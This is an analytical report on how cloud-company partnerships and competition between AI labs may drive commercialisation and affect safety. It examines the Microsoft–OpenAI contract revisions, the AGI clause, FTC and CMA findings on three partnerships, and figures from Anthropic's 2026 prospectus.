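# How cloud partnerships and competition between AI labs affect commercialisation and safety

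## Why AI labs depend on cloud companies, and what the pressure argument claims

Frontier labs are companies that train artificial intelligence (AI) models that are among the most capable available. The best known are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, Anthropic, which makes Claude, and Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini. Training them takes more computing power, or compute, than an independent company can usually pay for from its own income. OpenAI and Anthropic have therefore made long-term deals with Microsoft, Amazon, Google and other cloud companies, which rent out computers over the internet. In a cloud partnership, the cloud company also invests in the lab, sells the lab's models to its own customers, or both.

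Many researchers and former lab employees think that these deals, together with rivalry between labs, lead developers to release products sooner and take less care over safety. This is the pressure argument. Parts of it rest on the labs' own statements, but it combines several claims, some of which could be true while others are false.

### What the compute is for

A model of this kind is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that determine what the program produces in answer to a request. Training sets those numbers. *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a staff report from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US competition and consumer regulator, describes the process. In pretraining, the developer runs an enormous body of text through the model. Meta used more than 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) for its Llama 3 model, which the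 report estimates is equivalent to roughly 112 million novels. Fine-tuning then uses smaller sets of examples, often people's rankings of the model's answers. Once the model is ready, every answer requires new computation, called inference. A lab therefore spends heavily on training before it has anything to sell, and then pays for inference, which costs more as its audience grows. ChatGPT had over 300 million weekly users at the end of 2024, most of whom paid nothing.

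Training and inference both run on specialised chips that perform huge numbers of calculations at once. Developers spread the work over many chips, so they also need fast networks between the chips, buildings to house them, cooling and a lot of electricity. In April 2024 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that the models then in training cost close to $1 billion each, and that he expected models to cost $5 billion or $10 billion in 2025 and 2026.

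To run its own machines, a lab would need data centres, which take land, permits, years of planning and a great deal of money. Microsoft's capital spending reached $19 billion in a single quarter of 2024, nearly all of it for cloud and AI. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also design some AI chips that they do not sell, so developers can only rent them. In 2023 some developers reportedly waited months for access to AI servers. A cloud partner can get a lab access sooner, offer discounts well beyond certain advertised ones, and build machines to the lab's needs, as Microsoft did in 2020 with a supercomputer reserved for OpenAI. One of the companies that FTC staff questioned had written internally that only a few developers could improve on the best existing models, and that partnerships were an important way to get the compute to do so.

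### How OpenAI came to need a partner

OpenAI, founded as a nonprofit in December 2015, relied on cloud companies before any of them had invested in it. In the founding announcement, OpenAI (2015) described its research as free from financial obligations and named donors, including Amazon's cloud business, who had together committed $1 billion. The founders expected to spend only a tiny fraction of that in the next few years. According to a later history by OpenAI (2024), cash donations came to $137 million. Amazon also gave $1.8 million in credits and discounts, and Microsoft's Azure and Google Cloud each gave at least $50 million.

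OpenAI's researchers at first thought that ideas mattered more than big computers, but by March 2019 they had changed their minds. OpenAI (2019) announced that the most dramatic AI systems used the most compute, and that the organisation would grow much faster than planned and need billions of dollars for cloud services, staff and supercomputers. To raise the money, it created a "capped-profit" company under the nonprofit's control. First-round investors could earn up to 100 times their stake, and the nonprofit would own anything beyond that. TechCrunch calculated that an investor who put in $10 million would reach the cap only after $1 billion in returns, and some people doubted that this was a limit at all. The rules for the board were stricter. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake, and only directors without one could vote where the investors' interests and the mission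 might conflict.

Four months later, in July 2019, Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI and became its exclusive cloud provider and its preferred partner for commercialising new technology. OpenAI (2019) said in its announcement that the most obvious way to cover costs was to build a product, "but that would mean changing our focus", so it would license some of its technology instead. Microsoft (2019) presented safe and trustworthy AI as a critical reason for the partnership. *Microsoft Invests $1 Billion in Partnership With Elon Musk’s OpenAI* (Bass, 2019) reported that Microsoft also gained a prominent cloud customer. The money seemed unlikely to last. That October, *OpenAI Will Need More Capital Than Any Non-Profit Has Ever Raised* (Vanian, 2019) called it petty cash compared with what OpenAI would need, and OpenAI's own estimate for building artificial general intelligence (AGI) was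 on the order of $10 billion. AGI means, roughly, AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work, though labs and contracts define it differently.

OpenAI's plan to avoid products lasted about a year. OpenAI recalled that by 2020 it had to show that its technology could earn revenue before AGI if it wanted to raise more capital, so it built its first product. ChatGPT followed in 2022. In October 2025, OpenAI replaced its capped-profit structure with a public benefit corporation, which must weigh a stated public purpose alongside its shareholders' returns. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the nonprofit held 26% and Microsoft roughly 27% when the change took effect. The nonprofit kept control through its right to appoint and replace the directors.

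### Who pays for whom

OpenAI and Anthropic are independent labs that buy compute from their own investors. By January 2025, Microsoft had invested $13.75 billion in OpenAI, while Amazon had invested $8 billion and Google $2.55 billion in Anthropic, according to public figures collected by FTC staff.

Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI can rely on a larger business or a wealthy owner to fund their research. Google bought DeepMind in 2014, reportedly for more than $500 million, and the DeepMind team now builds Gemini. Meta can draw on its social-media income, and xAI belongs to Elon Musk's group of companies. These labs can avoid a deal like the one OpenAI made with Microsoft, but they still face financial pressure because a parent company can demand a return as firmly as any outside investor.

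Microsoft, Amazon and Google each supply a partner lab with computing, and the FTC noted when it released the study that each also develops its own AI models. One of them described its partnership internally as a "bridge" until its own model could compete. The overlap is greatest at Google, which owns DeepMind and both invests in Anthropic and rents computers to it. When a lab's cloud supplier is also its competitor, outsiders will struggle to tell which relationship influenced a given decision.

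### The three links

The pressure argument runs as follows.

1. Compute creates obligations. A lab that needs billions of dollars of computing power takes on investors, long contracts and promises to spend.
2. Obligations create a need for revenue. To meet them, or to persuade investors to put in more, the lab has to sell things and keep bringing out new ones.
3. Rivalry makes delay costly. A lab that waits for more safety work may lose customers, staff and investors to one that does not, so safety work gives way.

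OpenAI's account of its own history closely fits the path from compute to products. The company needed capital for compute, and then needed a product to raise more capital. But OpenAI wrote that account in December 2024 while arguing for a structure more attractive to investors, which gave it a reason to describe its commercial turn as a necessity. The account also concerns raising capital in general, and OpenAI doesn't claim in it that Microsoft asked for a product. In 2019 the partnership even seemed likely to protect OpenAI from commercial pressure, since licensing to Microsoft was supposed to spare it from building products. A rich partner can give a lab more time before it has to commercialise, but whether it does depends on what the contract requires and how much money the lab must still find elsewhere.

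*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a textbook chapter from the French Center for AI Safety, gives the clearest statement of the claim about rivalry. If one company cuts its safety testing to release earlier, its expected market position improves and its competitors' positions worsen, so they cut their testing too. In the end, every company has tested less than it wanted to, and none has a better market position. Economists have turned this reasoning into formal race models. Grey and Segerie add that a company that sincerely wants to keep its standards cannot credibly promise to do so when nobody can enforce the promise. OpenAI had the same worry early on. In the March 2019 announcement, it said it was willing to merge with a like-minded organisation, even if its investors received nothing, to avoid a race that would make safety hard to prioritise.

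Grey and Segerie also give a counter-example. Drug companies compete fiercely and lose money with every month of delay, yet they rarely cut safety to get ahead, because regulators must approve a drug before sale, courts can impose ruinous damages, and doctors prefer medicines with a good record. If that is right, rivalry erodes safety only where companies lose little by selling an unsafe product, and Grey and Segerie argue that most AI developers are in that position. Their argument is by comparison, and the chapter does not test whether any lab cut its safety work because of a rival.

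An early release is also a poor measure of lost safety. OpenAI says its first product taught it that safety in the real world was very different from what it had expected in the lab. OpenAI has a commercial interest in believing this, but it could still be true. Evidence for the rivalry claim would have to show that a particular test, safeguard or research team received fewer resources than it otherwise would have.

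Partnerships and rivalry also reinforce each other. Competitors' spending raises the amount a lab needs to stay at the frontier, so it has to seek more money from investors and cloud companies. In 2024, OpenAI cited the hundreds of billions of dollars that major companies were investing in AI and concluded that it had to raise more capital than it had imagined. In principle, a lab could face either pressure without the other. It could owe its cloud provider a large sum despite having no rivals, or be in a desperate race despite having a generous owner and no debts.

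### Other explanations for the same behaviour

The founders may simply have wanted to build the most powerful AI and to be first. OpenAI said in 2015 that it hoped to grow into a leading research institution. By the time Microsoft invested, it had already decided to scale up and had created its for-profit company. On this view, the lab's ambition led to both the cloud partnership and the products.

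Ordinary investors could put much the same pressure on a lab as a cloud partner. The company OpenAI set up in 2019 raised over $100 million before Microsoft invested, from backers including Khosla Ventures and Reid Hoffman's charitable foundation, and it also offered employees a financial stake. After the 2025 restructuring, current and former employees and investors other than Microsoft held 47% of OpenAI, and they gain from its growth regardless of who owns the data centres.

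Competition with China gives labs and governments a reason to hurry that is unrelated to cloud bills. Ferguson (2025), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, warned that a rush to regulate could move AI development to foreign states hostile to American interests. He named no country and was discussing regulation rather than release dates, but companies can use the same fear to justify moving quickly.

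Lastly, a product that appears soon after a cloud deal might have appeared without it. In July 2019 OpenAI listed an advance for every year since 2012, from image recognition to writing text, and credited them all to neural networks using increasing amounts of compute. Systems that keep improving this way eventually become good enough to sell.

These explanations could all be partly true, but they imply different behaviour. If cloud bills matter most, OpenAI and Anthropic should hurry more than DeepMind or Meta. If rivalry matters most, every lab should speed up when a competitor launches, however it pays for its chips. If ambition matters most, a lab's pace should change when its leaders change, even if its contracts stay the same. If technical progress explains everything, labs should release models at about the same level of capability, regardless of their debts or owners.

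### What evidence could settle

| Kind of evidence | What it could establish | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Partnership contracts | What a lab owes and what its partner may demand | Whether the partner ever used that power |
| Company accounts | Whether bills outrun income | How managers responded to the gap |
| Court records and insiders' testimony | The reasons people gave for particular decisions | How typical the chosen documents and witnesses are |
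| Economic models | The conditions under which rivalry would reduce safety | Whether real labs meet those conditions |
| Experiments and expert surveys | How people behave in staged competition, and what specialists believe | How executives behave with billions at stake |
| Release dates and test records | Whether testing shrank when rivals launched | Whether the rival's launch was the cause |
| Changes to safety promises | What a lab gave up, and its stated reason | Whether that was the real reason |
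| Delays and pauses | That a lab can hold back, and at what price | Whether it would do so again at a higher price |

The FTC study is the strongest material on these deals, and an unusually close look at them, because the agency could legally demand internal documents. But the staff examined only three partnerships, using company documents submitted up to September 2024, and published the results with many passages redacted. They studied competition between companies, not the safety of models. Ferguson, joined by a fellow commissioner, objected even to the staff's cautious section on possible future effects, arguing that such a short, narrow study could not support broad conclusions about the industry or the partnerships themselves.

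The deeper difficulty is the lack of a good comparison. Measuring Microsoft's effect on OpenAI would require a second OpenAI that never took the money, and measuring the effect of rivalry would require the same lab in a world where Google and Anthropic had stayed out. Comparing OpenAI before and after 2019 does not isolate Microsoft's effect, because within a couple of years OpenAI also changed its legal form, its view of compute and its technology. Comparing labs with and without cloud partners introduces selection bias, because the labs that need the most compute are the ones that seek partners, so partnered labs might move faster even if the partnership had no effect. For rivalry there is hardly any comparison group, since every frontier lab has competitors.

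Narrower evidence would carry more weight, such as a document from the time that shows a decision-maker tying a particular launch to a bill the lab had to pay or to a particular competitor. It would also help to find a case where one pressure changed and the other didn't, such as partners loosening a contract while competition between labs continued as before.

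## What the partnership contracts require

Microsoft and OpenAI have rewritten their agreement several times since 2019. The full texts are private, so outsiders depend on the companies' announcements, which leave out most of the prices, on press reports that quote unnamed people, and on what FTC staff saw in documents they demanded. The table compares four versions of the agreement. "Reported" marks a term that neither company has confirmed. An API (application programming interface) lets other companies' software use a model.

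| Term | 2019 | 2023 | 28 October 2025 | 27 April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusivity | Microsoft is the only cloud provider | The same, for research, products and the API | API sales only on Azure until AGI; OpenAI may buy compute elsewhere | None, but products ship first on Azure |
| Licence | "Pre-AGI" technology | "Pre-AGI" technology | Exclusive until AGI; models and products through 2032 | Non-exclusive; models and products through 2032 |
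| Revenue share | Not published | 20% in each direction (reported) | OpenAI pays until a panel verifies AGI | OpenAI pays through 2030, up to a total cap; Microsoft stops paying |
| Compute purchases | Not published | "Billions" (reported) | A further $250 billion of Azure | No change announced |
| Equity | A capped claim on profits | The same, with a $92 billion cap (reported) | About 27% of the company | Microsoft remains a major shareholder |
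| Role of AGI | Outside the licence | Outside the licence; $100 billion profit test (reported) | Ends exclusivity and the revenue share | None |

### One supplier, 2019 to 2023

In 2019, OpenAI made Microsoft its exclusive cloud provider and agreed to move its existing services onto Azure, Microsoft's cloud. FTC staff found signs in the change history of OpenAI's public code that engineers were still migrating in December 2020, 17 months after the agreement. Leaving Azure would presumably have taken a similar effort. On paper, though, OpenAI was selling only by-products of its research, because Microsoft's rights did not cover AGI, which OpenAI existed to build.

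In January 2023 Microsoft announced a larger investment, and the companies restated the exclusivity broadly, saying Azure would power all of OpenAI's research, products and API services. Microsoft also sold OpenAI's models. *Microsoft Has Generated More Than $30 Billion in Revenue From OpenAI's Technology* (Muppidi and Holmes) reports that for three years no other cloud company could sell them to businesses. But businesses bought more access directly from OpenAI than from Microsoft.

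The two companies also received a share of each other's sales. *OpenAI to Gain $50 Billion From Cutting Revenue Share with Microsoft, Partners* (Muppidi, Holmes and Palazzolo) puts Microsoft's share at 20% of OpenAI's revenue through 2030. Microsoft in turn paid OpenAI 20% of what it earned by selling OpenAI's models on Azure, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal*. If a bank bought $100 of access from OpenAI, OpenAI would keep $80 and Microsoft would get $20, and the split would reverse if the bank bought from Microsoft. Each company gained from any sale but gained more by making the sale itself, so they had reason to enlarge the market together and to compete for the same customers.

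A share of revenue is harder on a young company than a share of profit, because the company owes it even on sales that lose money. If running the model for that bank costs OpenAI $85, OpenAI loses $5 after paying Microsoft. To avoid the loss, it can charge more, make each answer cheaper to compute, or sell something with a better margin. The revenue share therefore puts commercial pressure on OpenAI, though OpenAI could respond without skipping any safety tests.

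Microsoft's investment at this stage bought a claim on profits up to a cap, which press accounts cited by FTC staff put at $92 billion. An investor whose profits are capped gains nothing from growth beyond the cap, so it has some reason to prefer profits soon over a much bigger business later. Microsoft also paid in instalments. Of the $13 billion it committed, it had paid $11.7 billion by the end of 2025, according to a summary of its accounts by Game Industry Library (2026). Whether Microsoft could have withheld an instalment over a disagreement is not public.

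### October 2025: a bigger bill and a looser tie

By late 2024 OpenAI's leaders were complaining that Microsoft supplied servers too slowly, according to a press report that FTC staff cite. In January 2025 Microsoft gave up exclusivity on new capacity in return for a right of first refusal, so OpenAI had to offer Microsoft each new order before going elsewhere. In October, OpenAI (2025) announced that Microsoft no longer had this right and that OpenAI had contracted to buy a further $250 billion of Azure services.

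OpenAI's $250 billion commitment to Microsoft is about 19 times what Microsoft had committed to invest. The announcement gave no schedule, so the yearly burden is hard to judge. It would be $50 billion a year over five years or $25 billion a year over ten. OpenAI made the commitment partly in exchange for the freedom to use other suppliers.

Microsoft supported OpenAI's corporate restructuring and emerged with a stake of roughly 27%, which the companies valued at about $135 billion. Ordinary equity has no cap on returns, so Microsoft now gains from whatever OpenAI is worth in the long run. That could make Microsoft a more patient partner, or a more eager one if investors reward frequent launches, and the contract is compatible with either.

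Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models and products was extended through 2032 and now covered models built after AGI. Its rights to "research IP" (intellectual property), meaning the confidential methods OpenAI uses to develop its systems, would end when the panel verified AGI or in 2030, whichever came first. Research IP also included models that OpenAI meant only for internal use. Microsoft kept its rights to model weights, architecture, and the code for fine-tuning and running models, which did not count as research IP. It could therefore go on running and adapting OpenAI's finished models after it had lost its rights to OpenAI's newer methods.

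OpenAI also gained the right to develop products with other companies, although any resulting API products had to stay on Azure. It could serve US national security customers on any cloud, and it could publish the weights of models that met capability criteria, which the announcement did not specify.

### April 2026: exclusivity for certainty

The Azure restriction lasted six months. In February 2026 OpenAI and Amazon announced that Amazon's cloud would be the only outside cloud to distribute Frontier, OpenAI's platform for companies that run teams of AI agents. *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again* (Foley, 2026) reports that Amazon planned to invest $50 billion in return. Microsoft worried that the plan breached its contract and reportedly considered legal action, but it never sued. The Decoder, citing The Information, says that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and Microsoft's,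 Satya Nadella, personally negotiated a new version of the contract.

Under the terms that OpenAI (2026) published on 27 April, OpenAI may sell all its products on any cloud. Microsoft keeps its licence through 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive. Microsoft stops paying OpenAI a share of its Azure sales, while OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft through 2030, at an unchanged percentage and up to a total cap. A person familiar with Microsoft's position told The Irish Times (*OpenAI and Microsoft loosen ties in revised AI deal*, 2026), "We gave up exclusivity in return for certainty." OpenAI also said it was winding down the transfer of frontier research to Microsoft, except what Microsoft needs to sell the models.

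In the bank example, Microsoft now keeps the whole $100 from a sale on Azure. OpenAI keeps $80 of every $100 it sells itself until it reaches the cap, and it can sell on every major cloud. Both companies therefore have more reason than before to sell OpenAI's models themselves. OpenAI's products must still ship first on Azure, unless Microsoft cannot support what they need and chooses not to, so a delay at Microsoft could slow OpenAI a little by holding up a launch on every cloud.

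### How much the cap matters

OpenAI's announcement did not give the revenue-share percentage or the cap. The Information reported that at 20% OpenAI might have paid Microsoft as much as $135 billion through 2030 if it met its revenue goals, and that the new terms would save OpenAI $97 billion. The difference, $38 billion, is the cap. Reuters, in *OpenAI, Microsoft agree to cap revenue-sharing at $38 billion, The Information reports* (2026), could not immediately verify that figure. One person told The Irish Times that the cap was probably annual, which conflicts with the companies' phrase "total cap".

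Suppose that the reported figures are right and that OpenAI earns $70 billion a year, a number chosen only for illustration:

- 20% of $70 billion is $14 billion a year.
- $38 billion divided by $14 billion a year is about 2.7 years.

If payments count towards the cap from 27 April 2026, OpenAI would finish paying in about January 2029. If earlier payments also count, OpenAI has already paid part of the total and would finish sooner. The start date needs to be checked before this estimate is used, and neither the 20% nor the $38 billion is confirmed.

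The cap has an effect only if revenue is high. From the same starting date, OpenAI would have to average about $41 billion a year to reach it by the end of 2030, and would otherwise pay 20% throughout. If OpenAI earned more than that, the cap would limit its total payments to its partner, and an extra sale would only bring those payments forward. A lab that expects to reach the cap therefore keeps nearly the full value of each additional sale, which makes growth more rewarding.

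Microsoft's accounts do not show the percentage. *Microsoft (NASDAQ: MSFT) Books $24.1 Billion From OpenAI* (Prior, 2026) reports one figure for the year to June 2026 that combines revenue-share payments with other business between the companies. OpenAI has filed confidentially for a stock-market listing (CBS News, *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*), and a prospectus might give the percentage.

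### The AGI clause, step by step

For most of the partnership, Microsoft's largest uncertainty was a clause that excluded AGI from its licence and other commercial terms with OpenAI. OpenAI defined AGI as a "highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". According to OpenAI's description of its structure before the 2025 restructuring, the nonprofit's board would decide when a system met that definition. OpenAI presented the clause as a safeguard that reserved AGI for the nonprofit and humanity.

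On this description, Microsoft would have kept its rights to earlier models but had no claim to the most valuable one. HotHardware's *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models* reports a starker loss, in which Microsoft risked losing access to OpenAI's technology as soon as OpenAI declared AGI.

The definition leaves open whether physical work counts and whether "most" refers to jobs, hours or wages. A board that wanted to get out of the contract could interpret it broadly, though a partner with billions at stake could argue in court for a strict reading. OpenAI could benefit from this ambiguity without declaring AGI, because the possibility of a declaration gave it bargaining power.

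In December 2024 The Information reported that the companies had agreed on a more measurable test in 2023. Under that test, OpenAI would have reached AGI only once it had systems capable of generating the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. Neither company has published such a definition. If the report is accurate, the clause worked against its original purpose, because OpenAI could keep its most advanced system from a commercial partner only after showing that it could earn that partner and the other early investors about $100 billion. Even this test left room for dispute, because judging whether a system is "capable of generating" a profit requires a forecast.

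From October 2025, an independent expert panel had to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. The announcement did not say who would choose the experts or what definition they would apply. Microsoft's licence to models would now survive AGI, which removed its worst risk. But OpenAI still had a financial reason to claim AGI early, and Microsoft had one to contest the claim, because a finding of AGI would have ended Microsoft's exclusive rights and OpenAI's revenue-share payments. Before 2030, it would also have ended Microsoft's access to research methods. At the illustrative $14 billion a year, each year by which the finding came sooner would have been worth $14 billion to OpenAI, less whatever it still owed from earlier sales.

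The April 2026 version replaced the event with fixed dates, 2030 for the revenue share and 2032 for the licence, whatever OpenAI's technology can do by then. OpenAI no longer gains contractually from announcing AGI, so it has no contractual reason to exaggerate its progress. But it also can no longer use an AGI declaration to take a system out of the licence, which might have mattered for safety if, for example, it built a system in 2029 that it considered too dangerous to hand to a commercial partner. The 2025 terms included "appropriate safety guardrails" for models built after AGI. The April announcement does not mention guardrails, and neither company has explained whether they still apply.

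### What FTC staff found in three partnerships

The Microsoft agreement is the best documented, but other partnerships share some of its features. In January 2024 the FTC ordered the companies involved in three partnerships to hand over information for its study. The partnerships were Microsoft's with OpenAI and the separate ones that Amazon and Google have with Anthropic, and together they had attracted over $20 billion of investment. To protect trade secrets, FTC staff often wrote "at least one partnership" without naming it, so many of their findings can't be linked to a particular lab.

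The cloud companies had significant stakes in the labs but not voting control. Amazon and Google reportedly hold non-voting shares in Anthropic. Microsoft had a non-voting observer seat on OpenAI's board, which it gave up in July 2024, and one person sat on the boards of both Microsoft and OpenAI for more than three years. In at least one partnership, the cloud company's executives could consult with or advise the lab, and in at least one, the cloud company received advance notice of important decisions. Staff warned that companies differed in how far they used such rights. Microsoft and OpenAI also had a joint safety board to review models before deployment.

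**Exclusivity.** Multiple deals limited how a lab could work with other companies. Under at least one, the lab effectively could not release a new model itself before launching it on the partner's cloud, or offer its direct customers a substantially better model than the partner's customers got. A cloud company's internal notes show that such parity could extend to features, prices, marketing and sales commissions. A rule like this may prevent a lab from trying a model on its own customers for a few weeks, as a precaution, before a much larger company starts selling it, though it does not force the lab to launch early.

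**Spending.** In September 2023 Anthropic reportedly agreed to spend $4 billion on Amazon's cloud over five years. It also promised Google at least $3 billion. Staff called this circular spending, because much of the cloud company's investment comes back to it as sales. One cloud company told the press it decided on investments separately from cloud contracts, but internal documents suggested several companies saw the two as linked. The chance of a large cloud commitment came first in one list of reasons for a partnership.

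The lab bears more of the risk than the cloud company. One cloud company reasoned that it could rent the machines to someone else or use them itself if its partner ran out of money. A lab with a minimum commitment, a promise to pay for a set amount of compute whether or not it uses it, has no such option. The spending terms are the strongest evidence in the FTC study for the claim that compute creates obligations.

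**Information.** At least one cloud company saw its partner's weekly revenue trends and customer counts, and at least one planned to train its own models on the partner's output. In at least one partnership, engineers spent most of their time working inside the other company. One participant called such staff the main way of passing on technology. A cloud company could also learn what data centres to build by watching what a leading lab needed. An internal document described a partnership as a multi-year "crystal ball".

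Anthropic's engineers help Amazon design its AI chips, which gives Anthropic chips that suit its models. Each program Anthropic writes for these chips may also make it harder to leave Amazon, because the software does not run on other makers' hardware and Amazon offers the chips only in its own data centres. However, Anthropic had two competing cloud investors when OpenAI was bound to one. Each deal adds an obligation, but the second also gives Anthropic an alternative if the first partner asks too much. The FTC study doesn't measure how much this alternative is worth.

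### What the regulators concluded

FTC staff deliberately drew few conclusions about how the partnerships affect competition. They listed possible effects on access to chips and talent, on the cost of changing suppliers, and on who sees sensitive information, but said that a proper analysis would need evidence from companies outside the study.

Ferguson objected to that list but still voted to publish the study. He thought AI might be the most serious challenge yet to the dominance of the largest technology companies, and he wanted the FTC to make sure those companies did not weaken that challenge by controlling AI developers. He told readers to skip the section on the future or read it with "tremendous skepticism". That advice is fair, but it does not apply to the contract terms, which staff took largely from company documents.

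Holyoak (2025), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, shared his objection but drew a firmer conclusion from the rest. She wrote that the study left no doubt that Google, Amazon and Microsoft play a significant part in shaping AI products. She also asked, as staff had not, whether contracts between businesses might include design requirements that change what consumers see. She was concerned about censorship but gave no example of such a clause. Such a clause could just as well weaken or strengthen a model's safeguards, and nobody has published the contracts in enough detail to rule one out.

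Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) examined the same three partnerships but did not open a full merger investigation into any of them. It could open one only if a deal met certain legal tests, and each of the three failed to meet them for a different reason.

- **Amazon and Anthropic (September 2024).** Anthropic's UK turnover was too small, and the companies' combined share of the market too low, for the CMA to have jurisdiction. It did not need to decide how much influence Amazon had.
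- **Google and Anthropic (November 2024).** The CMA concluded that Google had not acquired "material influence" over Anthropic, the lowest level of control that UK merger law recognises.
- **Microsoft and OpenAI (March 2025).** The CMA found that Microsoft had held material influence over OpenAI's commercial policy since 2019 but had not moved up to actual control.

The Microsoft decision matters most here. The CMA, which had access to confidential evidence, concluded that Microsoft could materially influence how OpenAI did business but did not control the company. It added that its decision was about jurisdiction and did not clear the partnership of competition concerns.

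### How Microsoft became a rival

Microsoft began hiring people to build its own models well before the contract allowed it to pursue AGI. In March 2024 it made a deal with Inflection, an AI start-up, and Inflection's chief executive, Mustafa Suleyman, became head of Microsoft AI. Microsoft was already in a strong position if OpenAI failed. In November 2023 Nadella had told an interviewer that if OpenAI disappeared, "we have all of the rights to continue the innovation", along with the people, the computers and the data.

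The October 2025 agreement let Microsoft pursue AGI alone or with other partners. If it used OpenAI's technology to do so before anyone had declared AGI, it had to stay under a limit on computing power, but that limit was far above the size of the systems then used to train leading models. At its Build conference in 2026, Microsoft presented seven models of its own, including MAI-Thinking-1, a reasoning model, which works through intermediate steps before it answers. HotHardware reports that Microsoft trained MAI-Thinking-1 from scratch on licensed data, without using the output of OpenAI's models.

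OpenAI's business helped Microsoft to build data centres and gave it years of experience in running large models, and Microsoft had rights to OpenAI's research methods. But HotHardware goes further than its evidence when it concludes that OpenAI in effect helped to train its biggest rival, because no public document traces a particular method from OpenAI into MAI-Thinking-1. "Rival" also describes Microsoft's intention better than its results so far, since HotHardware itself leaves open whether the model can match those of OpenAI and Anthropic.

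Microsoft now has partly conflicting interests in OpenAI. It owns a large stake and collects a share of revenue, so it benefits when OpenAI succeeds, and it sells OpenAI computing power. But it also offers customers its own models and works with Anthropic. If a customer drops ChatGPT for a Microsoft model, Microsoft gains a sale and loses a little on its investment. OpenAI must decide how openly to discuss a delayed or troubled model with a supplier that competes for its customers.

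### From rights to decisions

The terms that Microsoft and OpenAI have announced set no release dates, sales targets or limits on testing. If the contracts hurry OpenAI, they do so through financial pressure, because OpenAI has to pay for a $250 billion purchase and give up a share of its revenue. Its managers can choose how to find the money, and the announced terms don't require them to raise prices, seek new investors or shorten a safety review.

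The rights to information and consultation are even harder to interpret. A partner that receives advance notice of important decisions may have the chance to object to a delay, but only emails, minutes or witnesses could show whether it ever did. The FTC and the CMA could demand such documents, but they are competition regulators and were not looking for evidence of skipped safety tests.

The April 2026 amendment is almost a useful test of whether Microsoft's terms were a main cause of OpenAI's haste, because it loosened those terms while competition from rival labs continued. If they were, OpenAI should have become less hurried afterwards. But the amendment also let OpenAI sell its products on every other cloud and came with Amazon's planned $50 billion, so OpenAI had more to sell through other partners just as the pressure from Microsoft eased.

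## What company accounts show about the need for revenue

The contracts leave a lab's managers to decide how to find the money, and company accounts show how much they need and how soon. The fullest accounts so far are in the prospectus (Form S-1) that Anthropic filed on 26 October 2026. A company must publish this document before it sells shares to the US public. Anthropic added third-quarter results in an amended version on 2 November. According to Milwaukee Sun's *Anthropic prices IPO at USD 83 per share*, the sale could raise about $68.5 billion.

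Investors can sue over a misleading prospectus, so its figures deserve more trust than leaked ones. The threat of lawsuits also leads lawyers to list every danger they can think of, so a warning doesn't mean the company expects the danger to occur. Anthropic's list of risks runs to more than 90 pages.

### Sales, computing and losses

*Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) and *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) report the company's third-quarter results. *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth* (Asianet Newsable, 2026) adds the compute bill for that quarter. The table's first-quarter costs and operating loss are the half-year totals minus the second-quarter figures.

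| 2026 | January–March | April–June | July–September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $4.7 billion | $11.6 billion | $17.0 billion |
| Growth on the previous quarter | 132% | 144% | 47% |
| Compute and infrastructure | About $3.4 billion | $5.6 billion | About $10 billion |
| Revenue per dollar of compute | About $1.40 | $2.08 | About $1.70 |
| Operating profit or loss | Loss of $1.7 billion | Profit of $1.0 billion | Loss of $0.6 billion |

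Anthropic attributed its third-quarter loss mainly to a $2 billion non-cash charge for matching employees' donations and to $5 billion of compute bought at short notice. Without the donation charge, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. The short-notice compute made up about half the quarter's compute bill, at prices well above those in Anthropic's long-term contracts.

Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) explains that Anthropic orders most of its computing capacity 12 to 18 months ahead. Anthropic therefore has to estimate sales of products it may not have built yet. If it orders too little capacity, it has to turn customers away or pay the short-notice price, and if it orders too much, it pays for machines it doesn't need.

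The most quoted number in the filing, a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026, has little to do with the need for revenue. About $72.4 billion of that loss came mostly from notes that investors can exchange for shares. The notes became more valuable as Anthropic did, and accounting rules count that increase as a loss.

Anthropic is not short of cash either. The AI blogger thezvi notes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company had raised $141.1 billion by the end of June and still held about $131.7 billion. It can therefore pay its current cloud bills, and any financial pressure to rush out a model in 2026 has to come from future bills.

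### Seven totals for the same promises

Published totals for Anthropic's commitments run from about $266 billion to $895 billion. They differ because people counted different things at different dates.

- **$265.6 billion.** Tom's Hardware takes this from the filing. It covers minimum purchases as they stood at the end of June 2026 and leaves out leases of equipment, such as a $161.2 billion deal for chips with Broadcom.
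- **$417 billion.** Outlook Business' *Claude Maker Anthropic Files For IPO, Reveals $417 Bn Commitments* (2026) reports this as future minimum payments, including leases of equipment and data centres.
- **About $450 billion.** The Wall Street Journal, which thezvi quotes, counted cloud agreements in a draft of the prospectus. Anthropic can't cancel most of them.
- **$518 billion.** Reuters counted deals with six partners in a September draft, as CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout* reports. About 80% was non-cancellable or payable regardless of use.
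- **$542 billion to $567 billion.** Fortune added $125–150 billion of capacity that Anthropic has reserved for 2028 to 2031 to the $417 billion, according to UA.News' *Anthropic commits up to $567 billion for computing capacity* (2026).
- **$782 billion to $807 billion.** Tom's Hardware added up all the deals named in the October filing, including estimates and upper limits. The New York Times reached the same upper figure, which Muppidi and Hirsch, in *7 figures to figure out Anthropic’s business*, describe as what the contracts could total.
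- **$895.4 billion.** This is Anthropic's own total from the November amendment, covering purchases and leases that run as late as 2045. Anthropic had left the number blank a week earlier.

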